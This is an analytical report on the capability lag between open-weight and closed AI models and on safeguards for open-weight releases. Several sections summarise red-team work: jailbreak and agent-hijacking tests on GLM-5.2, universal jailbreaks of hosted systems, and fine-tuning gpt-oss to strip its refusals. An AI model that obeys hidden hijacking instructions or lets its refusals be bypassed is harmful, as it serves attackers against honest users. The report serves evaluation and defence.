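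thezvi also expects K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practice. He put it at least four months behind the closed frontier, with six as his median guess, while admitting that few people had yet had a chance to try it. On Epoch AI's index, K3's lag at release was 133 days, or a little over four months. If his median is right, the index made K3 look about a month and a half closer than it was.

### Testing conditions

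Errors in running open-weight models make the lag look too long, but nobody knows by how much. A closed model runs on servers that its developer set up, whereas the tester of an open-weight model has to find a host or install the model, and a mistake in the installation lowers the score. This mainly affects private benchmarks, because testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use other hosts that promise not to store data. Some of these hosts run the models slightly wrong, which can be hard to detect.

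CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.2 on two tests, GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026, so it is unlikely to have made a gross error in installing the model. But both tests consist of separate questions, so the matching scores are weaker evidence that the model was working properly in a long programming task such as PortBench.

Scores also depend on the prompt. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. All the models compared scored between 95% and 100% on those tests, so the prompt affected scores by at least as much as the difference between the best and worst models.

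Testers can often get better results from a model by improving the software around it, as AISI did with its scaffold. If testers improve that software using closed models and then reuse it for open-weight ones, the lag will look longer than it is. CAISI used the same standard agent software for most of its long tasks, which treats both kinds of model equally but may understate what either can do.

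Equal token budgets aren't straightforward either. CAISI allowed each model one million "weighted" tokens per PortBench task. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each token of new input adds 0.23, and each token of input processed, whether new or repeated, adds 0.02. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens, receives 500,000 tokens of new input and processes 20 million tokens of input in total because its history is sent back to it at each step. It has used 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000 weighted tokens. The repeated input uses more of the budget than the writing, so a model that needs many small steps can run out sooner than one that solves the task in a few large ones.

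A fixed token limit also disadvantages wordy models and, as AISI's cost figures showed, doesn't account for their price. Developers' own scores can instead favor wordy models. According to thezvi, Moonshot's published results for K3 all used maximum effort, typically with far more tokens than Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models use in similar tests. A customer who runs K3 at a cheaper setting would get weaker performance than those scores suggest.

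### Models that companies haven't released

A lag measured from a closed model's release leaves out any months in which the developer was already using it internally. Open-weight developers also hold models back for a time, but the measured lag already includes that delay because it ends when they publish the weights.

To compare when two developers were able to build models of equal strength, one would need

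difference in completion dates = measured lag + *c* − *o*

where *c* is the time that the closed developer held its model before release and *o* is the same for the open-weight developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a measured lag of 64 days, and Moonshot held the weights for at least 12 days while it sold access to the model. If Anthropic had kept the matching Claude model for 60 days, an invented figure, Moonshot would have finished 64 + 60 − 12 = 112 days after Anthropic. Outsiders rarely know *c*.

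Anthropic's cryptography work shows that such internal models can do things that matter to outsiders. On 30 November 2026, the company published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods based on mathematical problems that researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of Claude found the results.

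The papers pose no practical threat to deployed systems. One of them describes a quantum algorithm for the math problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American encryption standards from 2024. It is faster than earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes, it is still dramatically slower than existing attacks, as Anthropic itself states in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated that breaking even the weakest version of the standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 operations, Martin reports. The attack would also need a large quantum computer, which doesn't exist yet.

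The other three papers support the security of lattice methods. Software has checked the proofs against formal statements of the results, but only AI models have compared those statements with the papers, so the findings still need human review. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but doesn't know whether any improvement could threaten the real standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

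These papers bear on the lag because they suggest that the best public models may not be the best that exist. Raschka's comparison of 3 December starts from Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest closed model on his index that the public could use. Anthropic had a different Claude model working on new mathematics by November at the latest, since rumours of the result circulated for two weeks before publication. But nobody has published that model's scores on any of the tests behind the lag estimates, so its lead can't be measured in months. The result may also owe a lot to the time, computing power and expert guidance that Anthropic gave the model. Someone would have to give a public model the same help to find out.

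An earlier case gives a rough idea of the delay. In late July, Anthropic published two attacks found with Mythos Preview, a model that only selected organisations could use. One attack was on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other was on a weakened form of AES, a standard cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes the two findings as very different in quality. Anthropic had shared the HAWK attack with the scheme's designers in June, so the model could already help find such an attack at least four weeks before the public heard of it. That delay was due to responsible disclosure, and it applies to one result rather than to the model's release.

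On 2 December, three American agencies (ONCD, NSA and CISA) issued a separate warning, the *Joint Statement on Recent Advances in Cryptographic and Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026). It reported that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies judged that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They named no company, model or algorithm.

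It is unclear whether the statement concerns Anthropic's lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA referred to companies in the plural and left the lattice standards unchanged in its new guidance. In that guidance, the NSA tells operators of classified and military networks to remove several older methods but does not claim that anyone has broken them. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The warning makes it more plausible that several companies have unpublished results, but it lacks the details needed to show how far ahead their internal models are.

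### Direction and size of each error

In this table, "too short" means that open-weight models are further behind than the measured lag suggests.

| Source of error | Effect on the measured lag | Best evidence of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated tests | Usually too short | GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 1.5 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 38.4 on PortBench, though the tests also differ in subject |
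| Contamination and training for public tests | Too short | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones; secrecy probably explains only part of the difference |
| Closed developers' exposure to private questions | Too long on private tests | No estimate |
| More closed models tested | Too long | No estimate |
| Distillation | Too short as a guide to practical work | No measurement; thezvi's median guess for Kimi K3 is about six weeks longer than its lag on Epoch AI's index |
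| Faulty hosting of open-weight models | Too long | No estimate |
| Weak prompts or agent software for open-weight models | Too long | One prompt changed scores by 5 to 10% in CAISI's mathematics tests; two weeks of work on agent software added nearly 10 points in an AISI test |
| Token budgets | Either way | One DeepSeek run cost about a 45th as much as a Claude run on easy cyber tasks |
| Unreleased closed models | Too short, compared with the best model that exists | At least four weeks between the HAWK finding and its publication; no test scores for the model behind the lattice papers |

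## Tests of safeguards when the weights are public

Even a perfectly measured lag covers only what models can do. The harm a model makes possible also depends on how it responds to dangerous requests, and a hosted model and a downloaded one can differ greatly in this even when their test scores are the same. For example, CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber capability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 comes with its host's system-level safeguards, while GLM-5.2 run on a rented server has only the refusals that Z.ai trained into it.

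### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards separately from its capabilities, and this time it left the closed models' protections on. It tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus as they are offered to the general public. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 with no added safeguards, as they would run on a private server.

The first test used 30 requests for help with offensive hacking. Many hacking tasks are just as useful to defenders, so CAISI gave each request a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, and kept the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

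The second test used ten of the exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 never refused. These tasks involve real attack development but don't state a criminal purpose. A real attacker wouldn't state one either, so this result is the more worrying of the two. The same problem arises with closed models, because a criminal's request can look exactly like one from a company testing its own defences, but a company hosting a model can at least ask customers who they are.

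In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right.

The non-profit SaferAI got a harsher result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. The article relays a TechCrunch story and gives no details of the tasks. The most likely reason for the difference from CAISI's first test is that CAISI's requests used openly malicious wording, which benchmark tasks usually don't.

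GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document so that a model working for an honest user carries out the attacker's task instead. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. Against attacks that an automated system kept improving, it held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. People who run the model are likely to keep this protection after release because it benefits them. A business can likewise protect its customers by running an open-weight model with an add-on filter such as Shieldstral, a downloadable classifier from the French company Mistral. These filters don't stop criminals, who won't install them.

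### Hosted models vary widely

Keeping the weights private lets a developer protect a model, but some developers do this far more effectively than others. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak (a single technique that works across a range of malicious requests) for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it extracted with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

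The systems differed in how much work this took. AISI compared two leading ones, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new technique. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

That is real progress, but it comes from only two systems and from biology, one of the best-defended areas. The same model could be much easier to jailbreak for other requests, and basic jailbreaks that anyone can find worked on some recent systems from other companies. Open-weight models were also jailbroken very quickly, in about the same time as the less well-defended closed models.

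More capable models weren't reliably better protected. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a science test, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each developer puts into building and testing its defences.

When first released, a carelessly defended hosted model may therefore be about as easy to misuse as an equally capable open-weight model. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI got past the safeguards of two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, with hundreds of different universal jailbreaks. Google and xAI can still patch their models after such weaknesses are found, but Z.ai can't patch copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

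AISI believes that even good safeguards on hosted models mainly delay misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so it becomes increasingly hard to ensure that every model with that ability is well defended.

### From a lower bound to a worst case

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its trained refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that people have already produced thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only through prompts, so it calls its safeguard results a lower bound. A model that refuses nine out of ten dangerous requests in such a test may answer all ten after a user alters it.

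*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to measure the worst that an attacker could do with its open-weight model gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. OpenAI assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. It used its own training methods to produce a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. It then trained this version further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. OpenAI kept these versions private.

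In one biology test, the lower bound was far below the worst case. The released model scored zero on long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused them all. The misuse-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. Part of the increase came from the extra biology training, but a tester who could only prompt the released model would have recorded a score of zero.

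OpenAI mainly compared the tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. On four outside tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

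The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. The original model refused none of OpenAI's cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably expose the attack.

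OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded from these tests that even the tuned model didn't reach "High" in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

OpenAI was evaluating a model it wanted to release, but its comparison with rival models tends to exaggerate what gpt-oss added. It tuned only its own model for misuse and tested the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models as their developers had released them. Similar tuning would probably have raised their scores too. The test was lenient in other ways, because the training sets were fairly small, the agent software was simple, and OpenAI did not try training the model on the documents it had filtered out. A determined attacker might therefore do better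 than OpenAI's "worst case".

The reassuring result in hacking is also out of date, since Kimi K3 completed one full attack on AISI's simulated network in July 2026. AISI's network differs from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't comparable, but open-weight models no longer always fail at this kind of task. Wallace and colleagues had warned about this kind of gradual change. If developers compare each new model only with the best existing open-weight one, small gains could add up to a dangerous level of capability without any single release looking like a big change.

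Few developers seem to have repeated this test. As of their August 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Retraining can restore a skill that a model has only learned to hide, but teaching a model knowledge it never had should be harder. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, a study from AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. They trained several models of the same size and design from scratch, some on data with material related to biological threats and others on data without it.

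Their filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier could then identify which of the rest were really about dangerous biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

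The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they made a second version that never shows the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

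The researchers then tried to undo the protection. For comparison, they also tried to undo circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of harmful material.

| What the researchers did | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the questions directly | Held | Held |
| Trained the model further on unrelated, harmless text | Held | Failed quickly |
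| Trained it further on text about the filtered subject | Held for up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Supplied a passage that contained the answer | Failed | Held |
| Combined the last two | Failed | Failed |

The second row also matters to honest users. Companies routinely train open-weight models further on their own documents, and if the safeguard is circuit breaking, they could remove it without meaning to or noticing.

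The fourth row shows the main weakness of filtering. A model trained without data on a subject can still use a textbook it is given, and many models now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a dangerous answer is easy to find, a person could look it up without a model, so the model adds little. This argument is only partly convincing. Experts find better answers online than novices do, and the same may be true of models, in which case a filtered model would also be worse at finding answers. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

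Ten thousand steps isn't much in absolute terms, either. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more for little extra money. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But they don't know how much material an attacker would need.

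The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. They handled only text, had not been trained as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of their size. A multiple-choice test of harmless biology does not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. For gpt-oss, it removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data the company hadn't cut back in this way. The comparison provides little evidence about the kind of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because it tests the halving, and a model can still learn a great deal from half of a very large dataset.

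Filtering seems to work better for precise knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. It has done much less to stop models from producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts. Hacking is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this lowered the model's security score only modestly. The company's figure doesn't show how quickly someone could teach the released model the missing skills.

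### How long added protections last

Most other attempts to make open-weight models resist tampering start with a finished model and add a protection to it. The developers of these methods often report that the protection withstands retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the methods, even the best last only several hundred steps of retraining, and ordinary safety training lasts a few dozen. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

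*TamperBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested different protections against the same attacks and found that those added during safety training largely failed. A common set of tests is useful because a protection can withstand one attack and fail against a slightly different one, and the inventor of a protection chooses which attacks to report.

The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* deserves some of the same caution, because the researchers who built the filtered models also designed the attacks on them. Two of these researchers also led the 2026 paper that finds other teams' claims too optimistic. But they published the models, so outsiders can check the result. They also tried more retraining than any of the earlier studies they compared their work with, so filtering is still the most promising of these methods.

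It is unclear whether any of these safeguards can meaningfully hinder an attacker. With enough retraining on enough data, an attacker can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, so a developer can at best make this expensive. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of retraining steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Such protection may stop a casual user, but it won't stop the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's test.

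The alternative is to release less than the full weights. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own servers, so that nobody can run the model without connecting to those servers. This slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. A developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form, so that they work only on inputs that the developer has encrypted. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 is at least 28,000 times larger.

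## What developers release, withhold and delay

Developers can limit misuse by choosing who gets to use a model and when, which is simpler than encrypting weights or holding back a few layers. The table lists major releases from August 2025 to the start of December 2026. The third column gives the date the developer announced the model or first let outsiders use it.

| Model | Developer | Announced or opened | Weights | Conditions |
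|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | August 2025 | Permissive licence |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, US | April 2026 | None | Selected organisations only |
| Muse Spark | Meta, US | 8 April 2026 | 15 October 2026 | Large hosting companies need a separate agreement |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek, China | April 2026 | April 2026 | Permissive licence |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, US | 9 June 2026 | None | Open to the public, but offline within days |
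| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | Permissive licence |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 16 July 2026 | Late July 2026, due by the 27th | Large hosting companies need a separate agreement |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta, US | 10 August 2026 | 10 August 2026 | Free to download |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 14 August 2026 | About 28 August 2026 | Security review for companies above $10 billion |
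| Beam | Reflection AI, US | 5 October 2026 | Promised for October 2026 | Waitlist at first, then a permissive licence |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | Large hosting companies need a separate agreement |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 | Acceptable-use policy |

### Who publishes weights near the frontier

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, so anyone who wants strong weights has mostly had to get them from China. That reliance on China is fairly recent. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models has eight entries for 2023 and 2024: four from Meta, two from the French company Mistral and two from DeepSeek. Nine of the ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese. The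 exception is gpt-oss, which Amazon's *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS* presented as the first OpenAI models available to Amazon's cloud customers.

Lambert picked these models himself, but test scores show the same pattern. All nine record-setting open-weight models on Epoch AI's index from January 2025 to July 2026 were Chinese, and four came from Moonshot.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many Chinese developers started by building on model weights from the American company Meta, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). By June 2026, Rio de Janeiro's city government was publishing its own model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

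American companies returned to releasing open models in the second half of 2026. Meta published two models, and PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI released models that companies can run on their own servers. Reflection had first announced its model, Beam, with a waitlist and a promise to release the weights later in October. Under30CEO's *Open Weight Models Get a Big Test With Reflection's Beam* (2026) advised readers to treat the release as a promise until the files were available. Amazon followed with Ergo in December.

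There are more suppliers than a year ago, but the strongest open-weight models are still Chinese. In Raschka's December comparison, the best American one is about three months behind the best Chinese one. Amazon's results are more favourable to Ergo. However, Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on three of the benchmarks Amazon reported, and that Ergo does best on a test Amazon wrote itself.

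### Weights that come after the launch

Moonshot and Z.ai have started announcing models before publishing the weights. The delay was about 11 days for Kimi K3, two weeks for GLM-5.3 and 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported at the launch that Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 4 November, and Moonshot released them that day.

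One likely reason for Moonshot's delay is money, because nobody else can host the model until the weights are out, so every customer has to pay Moonshot. It charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, which Metro Libre describes as a third less than K3. After the weights come out, the licence still requires large hosting companies to make a deal with Moonshot.

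The delay can also help with safety, because a developer that learned something alarming from an outside test, such as the joint American and British test of K3, could still cancel the release. But two weeks leaves testers little time.

An announced release date gives defenders more specific information than any lag estimate, which provides only a rough forecast of when some open-weight model will reach a certain level. In late October, defenders knew which model was coming and when, and they could try it out on their own systems, but they had only 12 days.

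Meta took much longer with Muse Spark, releasing open weights 190 days after the first launch, but the open version may be a later model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the original on 8 April as a proprietary model and a clean break from Llama, Meta's earlier open family, though Mark Zuckerberg was already promising that the Muse family would include open models. Meta released the open-weight version on 15 October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. In August, Meta had said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. If Meta released that version, its delay may have been much shorter.

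Muse Spark also shows why it is hard to count closed models. In June, any table would have listed its weights as withheld. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back, so some of the models that are closed today may only be delayed open releases.

Other developers released the weights at launch, as with gpt-oss, Muse Glimmer and Ergo. Amazon has less reason to wait than Moonshot, because it runs one of the largest cloud businesses and can earn money from hosting Ergo even when others have the weights. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon runs the model on its own chips and charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, well below Moonshot's price.

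### Models that stay closed

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the model found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg. R Street, which argues against restrictions on open models, asks whether restricting one provider's model controls a capability or only who can get it easily. If Anthropic is right that GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, the restriction delayed wider access to that capability by less than five months.

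ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on a Tuesday in June and had taken it offline by Friday. Between those days, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting access for people abroad and for foreign nationals inside the United States. The apparent trigger was a jailbreak. Anthropic may have shut the model off for everyone because a company can't easily tell which of its users are foreign nationals.

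No developer or government could have done that with published weights. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that a rival, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 immediately afterwards and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run anywhere. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare sees these announcements as a response to the American order. Z.ai can't have built GLM-5.2 in a few days, so the order can have affected only the release's timing and marketing. The Commerce Department later reversed its decision.

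The episode gave customers a good reason to prefer open-weight models, even weaker ones. A hospital or city that builds its software on a closed model can lose access overnight because of a dispute unrelated to how it used the model. The ability to cut off access is also the main safety advantage of a closed release, and there is no obvious way to keep that advantage without exposing customers to this risk.

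### Is the supply narrowing?

By the spring of 2026, Meta had switched to closed models after a poor reception for Llama 4, and Alibaba had kept its strongest model private for the first time. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* recalls that some observers wondered whether other Chinese companies would follow Alibaba, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all continued to publish their best models. Transpacifica therefore concluded that Alibaba's choice was a business decision, not a government one.

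Meta has since reversed course. Alibaba may have too, as Business Standard listed Qwen3.8-Max among the leading Chinese open-weight models in August. Developers evidently change their minds within months, so one company's closed launch is weak evidence of a trend.

The more serious threat to supply comes from the Chinese government. In July, Commerce Ministry officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says the options included a ban on public release. Nine days after news of the talks came out, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI and also called for monitoring and early warning systems.

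A draft Chinese rule followed on 16 October. It would require an export licence for models above certain thresholds but leave hosted access exempt. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds as training with 10^26 computing operations, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on a relevant leaderboard. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from CNAS, a defence research centre in Washington, describes the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights.

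The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* explains that a model needs a licence if it meets any one of the thresholds. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters each, exceed the size limit. The leaderboard criterion is broader, because a model below the size limit would still need a licence if it performed very well. The rule therefore targets the releases that determine the lag.

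The draft's effect depends on how officials handle the licences. The Indian Express reports that open-weight models with users around the world would get "automatic licensing", a quick, procedural approval. A new model has no users when its weights come out, so the exemption does little for new releases unless officials also count the users of earlier models in the same family. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft much as The Indian Express does, and says Beijing wants it known that it can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

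Part of the new system is already in force. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which no earlier revision of the catalogue required. This rule is hard to apply to public downloads. According to the Indian Express, companies must name the parties, the destination and the end use, but a developer that posts a file for anyone to download doesn't know any of these.

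Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the registration requirement took effect. The release is the best evidence so far of how the interim system works, and it suggests that Beijing was willing to allow the release of a very large and very capable model. But registration is only a duty to report, and Moonshot had announced the release date before officials finished collecting comments on the draft rules. The first big Chinese model released under the final rules will be a better test.

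If Chinese companies did stop publishing, existing copies would remain in use, but open models would lag further behind closed ones. By Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model in the world on 3 December matched a level that closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, because it had matched Fable 5 but not Fable 5.1. A Chinese withdrawal would have roughly doubled the lag on that date. A few months earlier, before Ergo was available, the increase would have been larger.

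### What comes with the weights

Weights are still free to download, but licences for the most capable open models have become stricter. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model as long as they keep the licence notice. Its licence for GLM-5.3, released two months later, requires a security review for companies above $10 billion, according to Lambert's survey of licences. Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Muse Spark and Ergo also have custom licences. Google, however, has loosened the terms for Gemma, its open-weight family. The first three generations had terms that allowed Google to restrict use remotely, but Gemma 4 has a standard permissive licence.

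These conditions mostly affect big companies, especially cloud businesses that would otherwise sell the model without paying its developer. They hardly affect researchers or small firms, and they reflect developers' plans for making money more than concern about misuse.

Developers publish much less about how they made the models. Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the training data for its Nemotron models. The latest fully open model on Lambert's list of important research models is Olmo 3, from November 2025.

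Some developers also release useful extras. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot published a technical report with Kimi K3 and parts of its own infrastructure, including software that helps many chips work on one model and tools for running large numbers of AI agents. Such software makes it easier for other companies to host the model efficiently, but it doesn't help anyone find out what was in the training data.

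### What it takes to run them

The memory a model needs depends mainly on its number of parameters and on how many bytes the user spends on each:

size of the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually train with two bytes per parameter. Users can compress the weights to one byte or half a byte each, which usually lowers quality somewhat.

| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Size at half a byte each | Size at two bytes each |
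|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.4 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 0.55 TB | 2.2 TB |
| Muse Spark | 816 billion | 42 billion | 0.41 TB | 1.6 TB |
| Beam | 501 billion | 23 billion | 0.25 TB | 1.0 TB |

The numbers in the third column are much smaller than those in the second because all four models are mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many parts and send each token through only a few of them. K3.1 Pro uses less than 4% of its parameters for any one token, so it needs far less computation than if it used them all. But the next token may need different parts, so all of them have to stay in fast memory.

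Downloading the smallest version of K3.1 Pro takes about three hours on a one-gigabit connection, but finding a machine to hold it is harder. Mint says Ergo needs at least four Nvidia GB300 chips at half a byte per parameter, eight at one byte and 16 at two bytes, which is about 138 GB of weights per chip in each case. If K3.1 Pro needs chips in the same proportion, it takes about 11 at half a byte and 41 at two bytes. This estimate is rough because the memory needed for long inputs differs from model to model.

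A keen amateur can run smaller models. CNA reports that Muse Spark can run on two of Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studios, presumably in compressed form, and Meta designed Muse Glimmer for a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. This can hold even though the newest leading models are large, because a later and much smaller model can match an older large one. A well-funded group can run a large open-weight model as soon as its weights are released, while a person with one graphics card has to wait for a small model to catch up.

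For most honest users, renting access to a model makes more sense than buying the hardware to run it. A chip that holds part of K3.1 Pro costs the same whether the model answers one question a day or thousands, so a host with many customers can charge each of them much less. Amazon found that the average software task cost $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with K3.1 Pro. At those prices, few people would buy a rack of chips unless they had confidential data, a great deal of work for the model or a reason to hide what they were doing.

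Publishing a large model's weights has a limited effect in practice because many people use the model through a company that can monitor them and close their accounts, much as with a closed model. Unlike users of a closed model, however, they can choose among hosts, and a determined group can run the model itself.

### What download counts show

The best-known figure for reach is the nearly one billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites this figure from the South China Morning Post and argues that such reach gives China more influence in setting international rules for AI.

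A billion downloads means far fewer than a billion users, because software often downloads a model automatically each time it starts on a new machine. If a company tests its product on 100 new machines every day, and each one downloads the same small Qwen model, that company alone adds 36,500 downloads a year. Cumulative counts also include downloads by people who tried a model once or stopped using it long ago.

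Download counts understate the use of very large models, because a cloud company may download Kimi K3.1 Pro once and then serve it to thousands of customers. The counts therefore favour small models that run on ordinary machines, including many in the Qwen family. They are decent evidence that developers around the world build on Chinese weights, but poor evidence of how many people use open-weight models near the frontier, which is what matters most for misuse.

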